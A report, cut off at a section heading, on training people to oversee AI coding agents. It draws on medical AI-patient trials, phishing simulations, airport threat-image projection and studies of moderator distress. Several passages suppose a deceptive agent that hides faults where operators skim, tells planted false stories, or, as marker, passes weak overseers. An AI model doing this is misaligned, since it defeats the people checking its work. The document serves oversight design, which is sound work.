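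The operator's authority to stop the agent is easier to overlook. Brazil argues in *Sociological Fidelity in Healthcare Simulation* (2022) that team exercises may fail to transfer if they leave out power, hierarchy and professional boundaries. An operator who confidently blocks a faulty change in training might approve the same change at work because a senior engineer wants it released. The trainer could therefore play a colleague who complains about the delay. If operators need a manager's permission to stop the agent at work, they should have to ask for it in the exercise too.

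Practice may not be enough to make people use their authority. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* (Lamé and Dixon-Woods, 2020) describes a randomized trial of a 50-minute workshop that taught anaesthetists to speak up. In a staged operation, the anaesthetists had chances to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthetist. Those who had attended the workshop did not react significantly differently from those who had not. The main obstacle was uncertainty about whether anything was wrong, even though the participants had 15 years of experience on average. Operators will often be uncertain too, so the company should let them pause a change on suspicion while they run another check, and the exercise should have them practise this.

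Much of the rest can be simpler than at work. The exercise doesn't need the company's branding, real customer records or parts of the system unrelated to refunds. It does need enough ordinary code to keep the fault from standing out, and experienced operators may need a larger and messier system before they take the exercise seriously. Faults have to be far more common than at work, because an operator who met one in every thousand changes would get almost no practice.

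The company could test these choices by training some operators on the plain version and others on a close copy of their workplace, with the same faults and feedback for both groups. If the groups later had a similar d′ on new faults planted in the ordinary queue, the company could keep the plain version and spend the savings on more cases.

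## Trials of patients played by AI

A course with many varied cases needs somebody to play them, and actors are expensive, so medical schools have begun to use language models as patients. Trials of these AI patients resemble persona training because trainees practise on an AI playing a role and researchers then measure their performance. Older virtual patients largely followed scripts. They taught knowledge at least as well as traditional methods and may have taught skills better, according to a meta-analysis summarized in *Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed vs Clinician-Developed Virtual Cardiology Patient Scenarios*.

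Two randomized trials from autumn 2026 had other people judge the trainees instead of asking the trainees how much they had improved. *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested practice at talking to people with incurable cancer and found a benefit. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and colleagues, 2026) compared British medical students' results in two annual exams and found no significant benefit.

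| | Haut and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI patient | 26 students and clinicians | 22 students |
| Assigned to the comparison | 25, who read about the same skills | 28, who had normal teaching only |
| Practice with the AI | 30 minutes | At least ten sessions of 20 minutes or more, on top of normal teaching |
| Test | Video call with an actor, before and after practice | Communication part of the exams in May 2024 and May 2025 |
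| Judges | The actor and four people who watched recordings | Trained examiners |
| Average score with the AI | 0.52, then 0.67 | 117.95, then 128.91 |
| Average score without it | 0.59, then 0.65 | 115.07, then 121.18 |
| Extra gain (95% interval) | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.14), on a scale from 0 to 1 | 4.42 points (−13.61 to 22.44), relative to the pass mark |
| Dropouts | None, though 14 of the 65 who signed up never came | 13 did not fully follow the trial's requirements |

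### A gain after half an hour

The AI patient in the first trial was a 60-year-old woman with lung cancer, who appeared as an animated face on a video call. Both groups began with the same instructional video. The AI group then had three conversations with her, one on responding to emotion, one on being explicit about the prognosis and one on finding out what the patient wanted. After each conversation, the software pointed out missed opportunities and suggested better wording.

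The four people who watched the recordings did not know which group a trainee was in or whether a conversation came before or after the practice. The actors knew the order but not the group. The AI group improved more on all three skills, by 0.07 for responding to emotion, 0.08 for being explicit and 0.11 for finding out what the patient wanted.

However, much of the overall advantage comes from the AI group's lower starting point. The group began 0.07 behind the readers and finished only 0.02 ahead. A group that happens to start low will usually catch up somewhat without help, but here all of the catching up is counted as an effect of the AI. If half of the initial gap would normally have persisted, the benefit would be about 0.055 instead of 0.09.

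Reading is also a weak comparison, because the readers didn't rehearse or get feedback. The gain could have come from the feedback, or from rehearsing with any partner. Haut and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the AI would compare with an actor, or how long the improvement would last, since everything happened in a single session.

### No significant benefit in an annual exam

The second trial covered a year of exam results, but the students used the AI patient only in the last three months. The result was null, with an interval so wide that the practice could have raised scores by about one standard deviation or lowered them by more than half of one. The trial therefore doesn't show that the AI patient was useless, but it provides no evidence that it worked.

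Among the 17 students whose conversations the researchers could analyse, those who spent longer with the AI patient did not improve significantly more. The group was very small, and the students who chose to practise longer may have been the ones who were struggling.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The average gains in the table differ by 4.85 points, not 4.42. The paper also states both that the main comparison kept all 50 students and that the main analyses left out the 13 who did not follow the requirements, whose final results were missing. If those 13 were left out, the remaining groups may have differed in ways that assignment by coin toss would otherwise have tended to even out.

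The trials differ in too many ways to tell why only one found a benefit. One compared the AI with half an hour of reading and tested people straight away, while the other added it to a full course with human teachers. An employer that already trains its operators would learn more from the second kind of comparison. Exam results have not all been null, since Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier trial with 56 students in which those who practised on an AI patient scored 86.79 and those who did conventional role play scored 73.64.

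Actors may still be slightly better than an AI at playing patients for training. Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation*, had students at two British universities train with both, about a day apart and in random order. The 378 students who answered at least one survey rated their own skills on ten-point scales. Ratings rose by 1.14 points after the AI session and 1.50 after the session with actors. But nobody observed whether the students' skills had improved, and the ratings may have risen more after the session with actors because students enjoyed it more. The AI session cost about £33 per student and the session with actors about £62.

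### Practice can teach the wrong thing

A trial with novice counsellors suggests that practising on an AI without feedback can do harm. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, had 94 people with little or no counselling experience talk to three AI clients in turn. During the second conversation, which lasted 20 minutes, half could read AI-written feedback on each of their messages. Software then compared the first conversation with the third.

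The share of messages showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points among people who had practised without feedback and rose by 5.4 points among those who had received it. The rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the 15-point difference between the groups was (p = .001). Part of the fall may have occurred because the third client gave people fewer openings for empathy than the first. That can't explain the difference between the groups, because both met the same clients in the same order.

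Louie and colleagues suspect that the clients' reactions were responsible. The clients were sceptical when a counsellor offered advice, and both groups learned to give unsuitable advice less often. But the clients reacted similarly to warm and cold messages, so people without feedback had no sign that warmth mattered. They still became more confident in their listening skills.

A refund persona would have the same weakness. A good liar answers a vague question as smoothly as a penetrating one, so operators can't learn from the conversation which of their questions was the right one. The trainer has to tell them afterwards. This trial supports the debriefing more than the live conversation, since it had no group that received only feedback and no group that received neither feedback nor practice.

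The trial doesn't show how participants would treat a human, because their final conversation was with another AI client and software did the scoring. That matters less for operators, whose job is to deal with an AI. They would still need to be tested on a different model from the one they practised with, because they might have learned only how to handle that one.

### Keeping the model in role

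*Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* (Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes software that builds the instructions for each AI patient. The software starts with the facts of the case, including the patient's job, medicines and family history. It sorts the symptoms into primary and secondary ones, and the patient is not allowed to mention the secondary ones until after several exchanges. It then converts personality traits and an anxiety score from 1 to 5 into specific behaviour. For example, an anxious patient keeps asking for reassurance, while a stoic one plays down the pain. The instructions also include sample dialogue and repeated orders never to break character.

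Other teams give the model less freedom. Haut and colleagues' system contains a plan of how such conversations usually go. When it recognizes what the trainee has said, it chooses an outline for the reply and an emotion, and the language model only supplies the wording. The model answers freely when nothing in the plan fits. The team had tried scripted replies and a language model separately, but the scripted replies sounded stilted and the model strayed from the subject.

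A third design divides the work between five components, each of which uses a language model. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients*, describe what happens when a student asks a question:

1. Before the conversation, one component has turned the teacher's brief into a full personality, including what makes the patient defensive.
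2. A second searches the case record for facts relevant to the question.
3. A third judges the question, for instance whether it is open or closed, and chooses a strategy for answering.
4. A fourth writes the reply.
5. A fifth checks that the reply is relevant, doesn't repeat the question, reveals a suitable amount and contains nothing a patient wouldn't know. If the reply fails, the system corrects it before the student sees it.

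All this took about three seconds per reply. Dentists judged that 1.28% of the replies contained misleading information from outside the case record, compared with 4.72% when a single copy of the same model did everything. The two systems were about equally accurate on the facts of the case. The five-part system also had much fuller instructions about the patient's personality, so the checking may not explain the difference in misleading replies. The questions came from a prepared list, which is easier to handle than a conversation with students.

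A trainer could adapt this design for the refund session by writing a record of what the agent changed, which tests it ran and what false story it will tell. The checker's job would be harder than it is with patients, because it would have to let the planned lie through while stopping accidental errors. If the persona cites a test file that doesn't exist, an operator may catch it because of the model's mistake and conclude that they have learned to detect sabotage.

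### What still goes wrong

*Feasibility of Large Language Model–Based Standardized Virtual Patients* (BaHammam, 2026) gives the most detailed list of failures, based on 16 conversations between groups of dental students and two patients played by GPT-4o. The patients were usually too helpful. When one group typed only "Associated septoms?", the patient worked out what they meant and addressed swelling, fever and sensitivity to pressure. The patients never asked for clarification, however unclear the question. They understood dental jargon in almost every conversation, and in a few they answered questions that only an examination could settle, such as whether a tooth had an unusual shape.

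The AI patients also made stranger mistakes. When asked where it lived, one replied, "I haven't mentioned my place of residence." Another gave a date of birth that didn't match its age. BaHammam was the only rater and agreed only moderately with his own earlier ratings, but many of these failures are obvious from the transcripts.

Some of these faults appear in other trials too. Trainees in the cancer trial complained of robotic stock phrases, such as the patient thanking them for letting her express her emotions. Four doctors who tried the patients built by Elhilali and colleagues gave GPT-4 an average of only 3 out of 5 for realistic uncertainty and lapses of memory. Qu and colleagues found that their system tended to overreact to leading questions. One version also gave away most of its information early in the conversation, so building a patient from separate components doesn't guarantee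 that it will reveal information at a realistic pace.

Over-helpfulness is the most serious of these faults for persona training. BaHammam suggests that it arises because developers train commercial models to answer users' questions as fully as possible, which conflicts with the role. A refund agent might respond to "Anything else I should know?" by mentioning partial refunds. The operator would then pass by asking a generic question, even though generic checks were the most common reason that programmers missed silent faults in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Better instructions may not fix this, so BaHammam proposes a separate gatekeeper that checks whether the patient could know the answer before the model gives it. For a persona, the gatekeeper could check whether the operator's question was specific enough to deserve a revealing answer.

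### When an AI marks the trainee

Cheap personas create a lot of marking, and an AI could save time by doing that too. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, compared an AI's marks with those of teachers at a Beijing hospital. Each of 92 medical students interviewed an AI patient for up to 15 minutes. One of ten teachers then gave the student a mark out of 100 without seeing the AI's mark. Half the marks were for gathering information, which the teachers scored with a checklist, and half were for communication.

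Overall agreement between the AI's marks and the teachers' was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was higher for information (0.54) than for communication (0.29). A teacher's mark for a student would usually be between 5 points below and 7.5 points above the AI's. That range is wide, given that nearly all the students did well and the teachers' marks had a standard deviation of only 3.4. The lack of weak students probably lowered the agreement, and Gao and colleagues estimate that it might have been about 0.72 in a more varied group.

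The teachers weren't a reliable standard either. After accounting for the AI's mark and the case, differences in how strictly teachers marked explained 37% of the remaining variation in total marks and 52% in communication marks. Each student had only one teacher, so the study can't show whether two teachers would have agreed with each other any better than with the AI.

The paper says that the AI was relatively generous to weaker students, but its figures indicate the opposite. The teacher's mark minus the AI's mark shrank as marks rose, so the teachers were more generous than the AI to weaker students. The lowest mark from a teacher was 84, and the lowest from the AI was 77. An employer who used the paper's description to adjust the AI's marks would make them worse.

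Gao and colleagues consider AI marking suitable for practice, but not for making important decisions on its own. Elhilali and colleagues cite a more favourable study, in which GPT-4's feedback on students' interviews closely matched expert judgments (κ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement evidently depends on what the AI has to judge.

Suppose the payments company requires a mark of 90 before an operator may approve changes alone, and an experienced trainer would give one candidate 92. Given the disagreement found in Beijing, the AI's mark could be from about 85 to 97. The AI would fail some operators whom the trainer would pass, and they could retake the test. But it would also pass some whom the trainer would fail, and those operators would then review an agent's work alone.

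Such errors might not be random. An AI that believes a false explanation for a rounding rule could give full marks to an operator who believed it too. If a company uses the same model to write code and to mark the people who supervise it, a misaligned model could also pass the candidates least likely to catch it. None of these trials tested for this, but an employer can reduce the risk by using a different developer's model to do the marking and having people mark a random sample.

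Much of the marking doesn't need an AI. The trainer knows whether the code was sound, so ordinary software can compare that answer with the operator's decision and calculate d′. An AI could help judge the quality of the operator's questions, but its judgment is least dependable there, because that task is closer to the communication half of the Beijing marks. The AI's marks should therefore go into the feedback, and a person should decide on the certificate.

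### Patients usually want help

Even a reluctant patient generally wants the doctor to succeed, whereas a deceptive agent has a reason to improve its story as the questions get better. The chatbot in the British trial had instructions to be "reluctant to volunteer information", but a student who asked the right questions in a friendly way would eventually get it. The trials therefore rewarded people for building trust, but an operator has to keep checking the code even when the agent has been patient and polite. Practice with AI patients might even encourage the wrong habit if trainees come to treat a cooperative tone as a sign that the conversation is going well.

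The tests also had no equivalent of telling sound code from sabotaged code. Judges rated how well trainees communicated, so the scores can't show whether practice with an AI makes people better at telling an honest account from a false one. A test with dishonest patients would be a closer comparison. Elhilali and colleagues propose cases in which patients lie or withhold information, but only as future work.

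Realistic simulations are easier to create for overseers than for medical students. Everyone in the Beijing study knew that the patient was an AI, and those who answered a survey rated its realism at 1.8 out of 5 compared with a human actor. A language model makes an unconvincing cancer patient partly because it has no body and little emotion. It needs neither to play a coding agent, since real coding agents are language models too. Knowing that the persona is an AI doesn't make the exercise less realistic for overseers, provided they don't know whether it has sabotaged the change they are reviewing.

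The medical trials also didn't test trainees in real work; even the best of them used actors instead of dying patients. An equivalent trial for operators would need a comparison group that read written cases and got feedback on them, so that any advantage of the persona could be attributed to the live conversation. It should adjust for the operators' starting d′, test them several weeks later on sound and faulty changes from a different model, and include everyone's results in the group they were originally assigned to.

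## Field studies of staged attacks on working staff

Some employers already train people by staging attacks on them during ordinary work. Companies send their staff emails that imitate the phishing messages criminals use to steal passwords or install harmful software. Airports add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images that security screeners examine. Both practices resemble planting faults in an operator's queue. In large randomized trials of the fake emails, the lessons that go with them seem to make little difference to whether staff fall for the next one.

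### Fake emails and the lessons that follow

In the usual exercise, anyone who falls for a fake email lands on a web page that reveals the test and explains the warning signs. Security companies call this embedded training. Two of the three trials below tested it, and the third tested a course that staff took before they received any of the emails.

| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues | Rozema and Davis |
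|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 14,733 at a large company | 19,789 at a Californian health system | 12,511 at a financial technology firm |
| Fake emails per person | 8 in 15 months | 8, about one a month | 1 |
| Lesson | Optional web page after falling for an email | One of four web pages after clicking | Compulsory course beforehand |
| Clicks without lessons | About 5.2% | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| Clicks with lessons | About 6.1% | 12.0% | 10.5% |

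Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied responses to staged phishing emails at a company with businesses in logistics, finance and transport. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a lesson if they typed in their login details or enabled the code in an attachment, and the other half saw none. The half assigned lessons clicked more often (3,593 times against 3,087) and took more of the dangerous steps that followed a click (2,730 against 2,155), so the lessons may have done harm.

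A false sense of security is one possible reason. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the people who remembered the lesson said seeing the page had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and nobody knows whether the page caused these beliefs.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found that training had a small benefit at UC San Diego Health. They compared five random groups of nearly 4,000 people each. One group saw only an error message after clicking on a staged phishing email. The other four got either a page to read or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for. On average, the failure rate in these four groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the first. The difference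 was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about a new holiday policy.

The kind of lesson made almost no difference. With the ten emails weighted equally, the four trained groups clicked between 11.9% and 12.2% of the time.

Over half of lesson visits ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the lessons. They were as likely to finish a repeat lesson as their first one, so boredom with the exercises doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate.

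Among people assigned an interactive exercise, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who had not. The exercise may have helped them, or they may already have been more careful people, since finishing required answering every question. Ho and colleagues doubt that carefulness is the whole explanation, because people who finished the reading page had no such advantage. However, reaching the bottom of a page takes less persistence than answering questions, so it may not single out careful people as well.

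Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory lessons, which might keep people from leaving after a few seconds. They randomly assigned staff to video lectures with a quiz, the same lectures followed by interactive exercises, or no training. Within three months, everyone received one fake email. Training had no significant effect on clicking or on reporting the email.

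That result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the untrained group had only 462 people. The 95% interval runs from about 2 points fewer clicks with training to 3.5 points more, so the study could easily have missed a benefit as large as the hospital's. Training also seemed to reduce clicks on hard emails and increase them on easier ones. The paper describes this difference as not significant, but its p-value of .014 would normally count as significant. Fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard email, so this finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

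### Why the results differ

Earlier research was more favourable to training, but much of it took place in laboratories, where volunteers had agreed to spend time learning (15 minutes in one study cited by Ho and colleagues). Some workplace studies had no untrained group and only compared clicks from month to month. One email can fool fifteen times as many people as another, so clicks could fall sharply even if training had no effect, as long as the more convincing email was sent first.

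The disagreement between the two embedded-training trials is harder to explain. The company gave staff a page to read, and Ho and colleagues suggest that this format may partly explain the difference. In their own trial, however, the groups assigned to reading pages did about as well as those assigned to interactive exercises, and both did better than the untrained group.

Another possibility is that the lessons work mainly as reminders. The hospital sent a fake email about once a month, and the company about every two months. In a later study by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), lessons slightly reduced failures, but Ho and colleagues note that emails that only warned of consequences worked just as well. Neither large trial varied how often people received the emails, so this remains a guess.

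Embedded training also reaches only the people who fail. At the hospital, 56% of staff clicked at least once in eight months, and hundreds of them failed the eighth test after passing the first seven. The University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing* (2025) reports three experiments in which thousands of students received fake emails. Sending everyone an explanation days later protected people better than immediately teaching only those who had clicked. The participants weren't working staff, and the training company KnowBe4 supplied software licences and research funding. But the idea is easy to copy. An operator who correctly approved sound code should get a debriefing too, because they may have approved it for a bad reason.

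Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns at an American university. Staff who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. After adjusting for earlier behaviour and lasting differences between people, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects those lasting differences. If the effect were 7.1 points, though, the differences would explain only about a third of the gap.

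Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking. Repeat clicking largely disappeared after lessons that discussed emotional tactics or encouraged people to report suspicious emails, but each lesson accompanied only one email, and the emails differed too. In a randomized comparison at a hospital (Yeng, 2026), staff who had received a psychological prompt beforehand clicked less, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that the prompt worked.

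### What these trials mean for operators

Phishing trials usually count clicks on fake emails and ignore what happens to genuine ones, so even the hospital's 1.7-point improvement could have come from staff becoming more suspicious of all email without getting better at spotting fakes. Clicking is also an imperfect measure of harm. In *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (2025), Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono found that click rates at a German university hospital were 9 to 23 points higher than the share of staff who went on to use the fake login page. An operator's score should likewise depend on whether they approve the faulty change, not on whether they open it or believe the agent for a while.

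Persona training could still work despite these poor results. A security lesson interrupts office workers who are reading email to get other work done, whereas operators are paid to look for faults, and their employer can set aside half an hour for the debriefing. But the trials are a reason not to treat attendance as evidence of learning. They also show why a course needs an untrained comparison group and equally difficult faults before and after training.

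Phishing emails will probably keep getting harder to spot. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) had AI models search for information about 7,700 people and write each of them a tailored email. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three cents each. A course that tested staff only on last year's generic emails would make them look much safer than they were.

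Technical help did far more than lessons in these workplaces. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, a short warning above the email cut clicks by 64%. A detailed warning cut them by 67%, which was not significantly better. Tolsdorf and colleagues found that sending the email to the spam folder or adding an explicit warning reduced use of the fake login page by 81% to 94%. These figures apply only when software has already recognised the email as suspicious. The company also put the warnings only on its fake emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. To use similar warnings, an operator would need a detector that flags deceptive sessions without flagging too many honest ones.

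### Weapons added to X-ray images

Airport screeners practice with software called threat image projection, which has a library of X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs. It occasionally merges one with the X-ray of a passenger's real bag, so that the weapon appears to be inside. The screener decides as usual whether to flag the bag. The software then shows that the threat was artificial if they flagged it, or what they missed if they let the bag through. The screener then examines the original image.

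The payments company could do something similar by inserting a fault into a copy of a real change, so the surrounding code would be as messy as usual. The operator would review the altered copy, be told about the fault, and then review the original. But an X-ray image only has to look right, whereas altered code has to run and the agent's explanation has to fit it. The company would also have to add to its library of faults regularly, or experienced reviewers would learn them.

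The system measures misses better than false alarms. A screener who passes a bag to which the software has added a gun has clearly missed it, but one who flags an ordinary bag may have good reason to want it searched. The company would have the same difficulty measuring false alarms on ordinary code unless it also planted changes it knew to be sound.

Planting threats should help staff notice real ones, because people tend to miss targets that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people in a laboratory to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The rare tools were no harder to see, but people had come to expect nothing and gave up searching sooner.

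Some of these misses may be accidental responses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people often realized their mistake just after answering, and that letting them correct it prevented many of the misses. Operators should therefore have a few minutes to withdraw an approval before the change goes live.

In a longer series of experiments, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found the effect hard to remove (*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*). They traced it to a change in the criterion, the threshold for flagging, while d′ stayed about the same. Several attempts to correct the threshold failed, but a short burst of practice with frequent targets and feedback on every answer worked. Afterwards, people kept a better threshold for a while, even though targets were rare again and they got no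 feedback.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) repeated this with 125 newly trained American airport screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. The screeners first searched three sets of simulated bags without feedback, and no more than 5% of the bags contained a threat. In the next set, half of the bags contained a threat and the screeners received feedback. They found a larger share of the threats in that set, and did better in a final set with few threats than they had in the first three. Extra practice could account for some of the improvement in the final set. The screeners were also new to the job and knew that the exercise was part of their evaluation, so the result is weak evidence of how experienced screeners would perform at a checkpoint.

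### When almost every flag is wrong

When faults are rare, most of an operator's flags can be wrong even if their performance never changes. Suppose the payments company runs 10,000 agent sessions, and ten of them contain a hidden fault. The trained operator from the first section has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 24%. They catch seven of the ten faults and wrongly flag about 2,398 of the other 9,990 sessions, so only seven of their 2,405 flags (0.3%) are right.

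The table shows what the same operator would achieve if faults were more common.

| Bad sessions in 10,000 | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,200 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 2,160 | 24% |
| 100 | 70 | 2,376 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 7 | 2,398 | 0.3% |

In the top row, which represents a course where half of the sessions are bad, about three in four of the operator's flags are correct. At work, the same skill produces more than 300 false alarms for every fault caught. Colleagues would soon stop taking the flags seriously, and the operator might too.

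For half of the flags to be right, the operator would have to catch seven faults while wrongly flagging only seven sessions. That requires a d′ of about 3.7, three times the operator's current level, and better training could not close that gap. It makes more sense to treat a flag as a request for another quick check, such as putting through a partial refund, than as a decision to stop the work.

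Lain and colleagues describe a workable system for reporting suspicious emails. Staff could report an email with one click, and software then examined it more slowly and strictly than the ordinary filter could. Over 15 months, the system handled 7,191 reports of emails that were not part of the exercise. Nearly half of these emails were harmless, but IT staff had to decide only 689 cases, about one and a half a day. Over-reporting was manageable because each mistaken report created so little work.

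One report can also protect other people. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it in 9 of 17 cases. One operator's report would likewise protect others if many copies of an agent made the same malicious change, but not if each copy hid a different fault.

The calculation so far assumes that the operator keeps flagging 24% of sound work, but the laboratory results suggest that after hundreds of useless flags they will probably demand more evidence before flagging anything. If their d′ stays at 1.23 and their false-alarm rate falls to 5%, their hit rate falls to about 34%. They then raise far fewer false alarms, about 500, but catch only three or four of the ten faults. Their skill hasn't changed, so another lesson on recognizing faults might not help.

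### How many faults to plant

An employer can keep operators alert by planting more faults, but operators learn how common faults are from what they see. With the mix considered earlier, one real fault per thousand changes and one planted fault per hundred, bad changes become eleven times as common. An operator who takes planted faults as seriously as real ones should then flag a change on about one-eleventh as much evidence, by the formula for the best threshold in the first section. This threshold is right for the queue as a whole but too cautious for the real work in it.

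Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how much work and delay the extra flags cause. Suppose the planted faults raise the operator's false-alarm rate from 5% back to 24%. In 10,000 ordinary sessions, the operator then catches between three and four more real faults and wrongly flags about 1,900 more pieces of sound work, which is over 500 needless flags for each extra fault caught. If each flag takes two minutes to check, that is about 17 hours of work per extra fault, which could be worthwhile for a serious fault in payment code. It would be absurd if each flag stopped a release for a day.

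Short bursts of practice offer a partial solution. An operator could begin the week with ten short cases, half of them bad, and get the answer after each one. The company would tell operators that real faults are much rarer, and plant only a few in the ordinary queue to check whether they were still looking. In principle, operators would then expect frequent faults only during the exercise. The airport study tested people soon after the burst, so the right interval for operators is unknown and could be a day or a month.

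The employer also has to know roughly how common real faults are before it can teach an accurate figure. Counting the faults that operators find underestimates the rate, because operators miss some. Random audits would give a better estimate, although measuring a rate of one in a thousand requires a very large sample.

### The price of staying alert

Even operators who know what to look for may stop checking if it seems pointless. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes an analysis by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the school. They argue that the pay needed to keep people checking an AI system's work rises sharply as errors become rarer, because almost everything they check is correct. A company might then rationally limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures without human review, or even choose a less reliable system because people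 monitor it more closely.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Imagine that an operator can either check a change properly or approve it unread, and that the employer can withhold extra pay if a fault gets through. Checking is worthwhile for the operator only if:

pay at stake ≥ cost of the effort ÷ (share of changes that are bad × share of faults that checking catches)

Suppose the effort of one check is worth £2 to the operator and checking catches 70% of faults. For checking to be worthwhile, the operator must stand to lose at least £29 for a missed fault if one change in ten is bad, £286 if one in a hundred is bad, and £2,857 if one in a thousand is bad. The operator keeps this money whenever no fault gets through, which is nearly always, so the employer pays more as the agent gets better. The amount needed may be even higher, because a hidden fault can go unnoticed for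 months and the operator may expect never to be blamed for it.

Planting faults reduces the pay that must be at stake to keep an operator vigilant. With one planted fault per hundred changes added to the one real fault per thousand, that amount falls from £2,857 to about £260. The trainer also knows at once when the operator misses a planted fault. In effect, operators watch as closely as they would watch a less reliable agent, without more real faults reaching customers. But withholding pay over a staged fault could cause resentment, and operators who fear losing money may flag everything unless false alarms are penalised too.

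Bastani and Cachon analyze incentives but don't measure how real operators respond to them. Some people check carefully out of professional pride, while others could lose concentration after reviewing two hundred changes with nothing wrong in them, even if they were offered a large bonus.

They also recommend using AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so people know where to look. If the refund agent often mishandles partial refunds, operators could check those closely and skim the rest. This would work well for honest mistakes, but a deceptive agent that knew the policy could put its fault in the part that operators skim. Some of the planted faults should therefore go there too.

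## Protecting the trainees

Personas and planted faults can harm the staff who train with them. Moderators may have to read abusive conversations written for the exercise. An operator who approves a planted fault may feel humiliated, especially in front of colleagues. Some operators may become so wary that they stop trusting sound code, while others may finish the course overconfident. An employer could also punish people for low scores on a test that is a poor measure of their work.

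Nobody knows how common these harms would be. The closest evidence on distress comes from content moderators and red-teamers, and most of the practical advice comes from medical simulation.

### Distress among moderators and red-teamers

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. They used the CORE-10, ten questions about distress in the past week, scored from 0 to 40 in total. Almost a quarter of the moderators (24.4%) had moderate to severe distress. An earlier anonymous survey found 34.6%, but distressed people may have been more likely to respond. The newer survey has less of this problem because it reached most of one workforce. But it had no comparison group from other jobs, so it can't show how much of the distress came from the work.

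Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly and monthly viewers scored about the same as those who saw it less often. If exposure is the cause, an occasional session may do little harm to an operator who otherwise sees no such material. Moderators who already see it daily are a greater concern.

In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) tracked 311 moderators at TaskUs, which gave them paid time for resilience training. The main measure was secondary traumatic stress, which people can develop from witnessing other people's trauma. On a scale from 10 to 50, it averaged 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Burnout worsened slightly.

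Those results are less reassuring than they look, because there was no comparison group, the researchers worked for TaskUs, and only 131 people provided data at the last stage. These 131 had started with an average score of 20.2, which implies about 21.8 for the 180 missing moderators, who had therefore started slightly worse off. Among the 131, stress rose by one point, which was not statistically significant.

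A single session can be upsetting too. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans who had attended regional universities to spend 45 minutes getting a chatbot to produce stereotypes about people from such universities. Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task, and the increase was large (Cohen's d = 1.08). The researchers were worried enough by five people's reactions to recommend follow-up support. One of the five described having a pounding heart and accepting the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them.

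The study had no comparison group, and participants gave the second rating right after the task, so it can't show how long the distress lasted. The material also attacked the participants' identity, which training with a refund persona doesn't require. But 14 of the 20 said they would have liked more time, and some felt empowered by protecting others from biased AI. A trainer therefore shouldn't assume an enthusiastic trainee is unharmed.

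Red-teamers may face an additional risk because they often have to play the attacker. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can cause guilt and shame that merely viewing the material might not. It cites an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual woman. They showed signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and some stress even when she communicated only by text. The argument relies mostly on comparisons with other occupations, and red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. In persona training, operators and moderators should mostly avoid this problem because the AI plays the villain, but red-teamers who have to provoke the persona may still face it.

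The simplest protection is to leave out distressing material that the lesson doesn't need. For example, a refund agent can hide a fault without insulting or threatening anyone.

### What the simulation standards require

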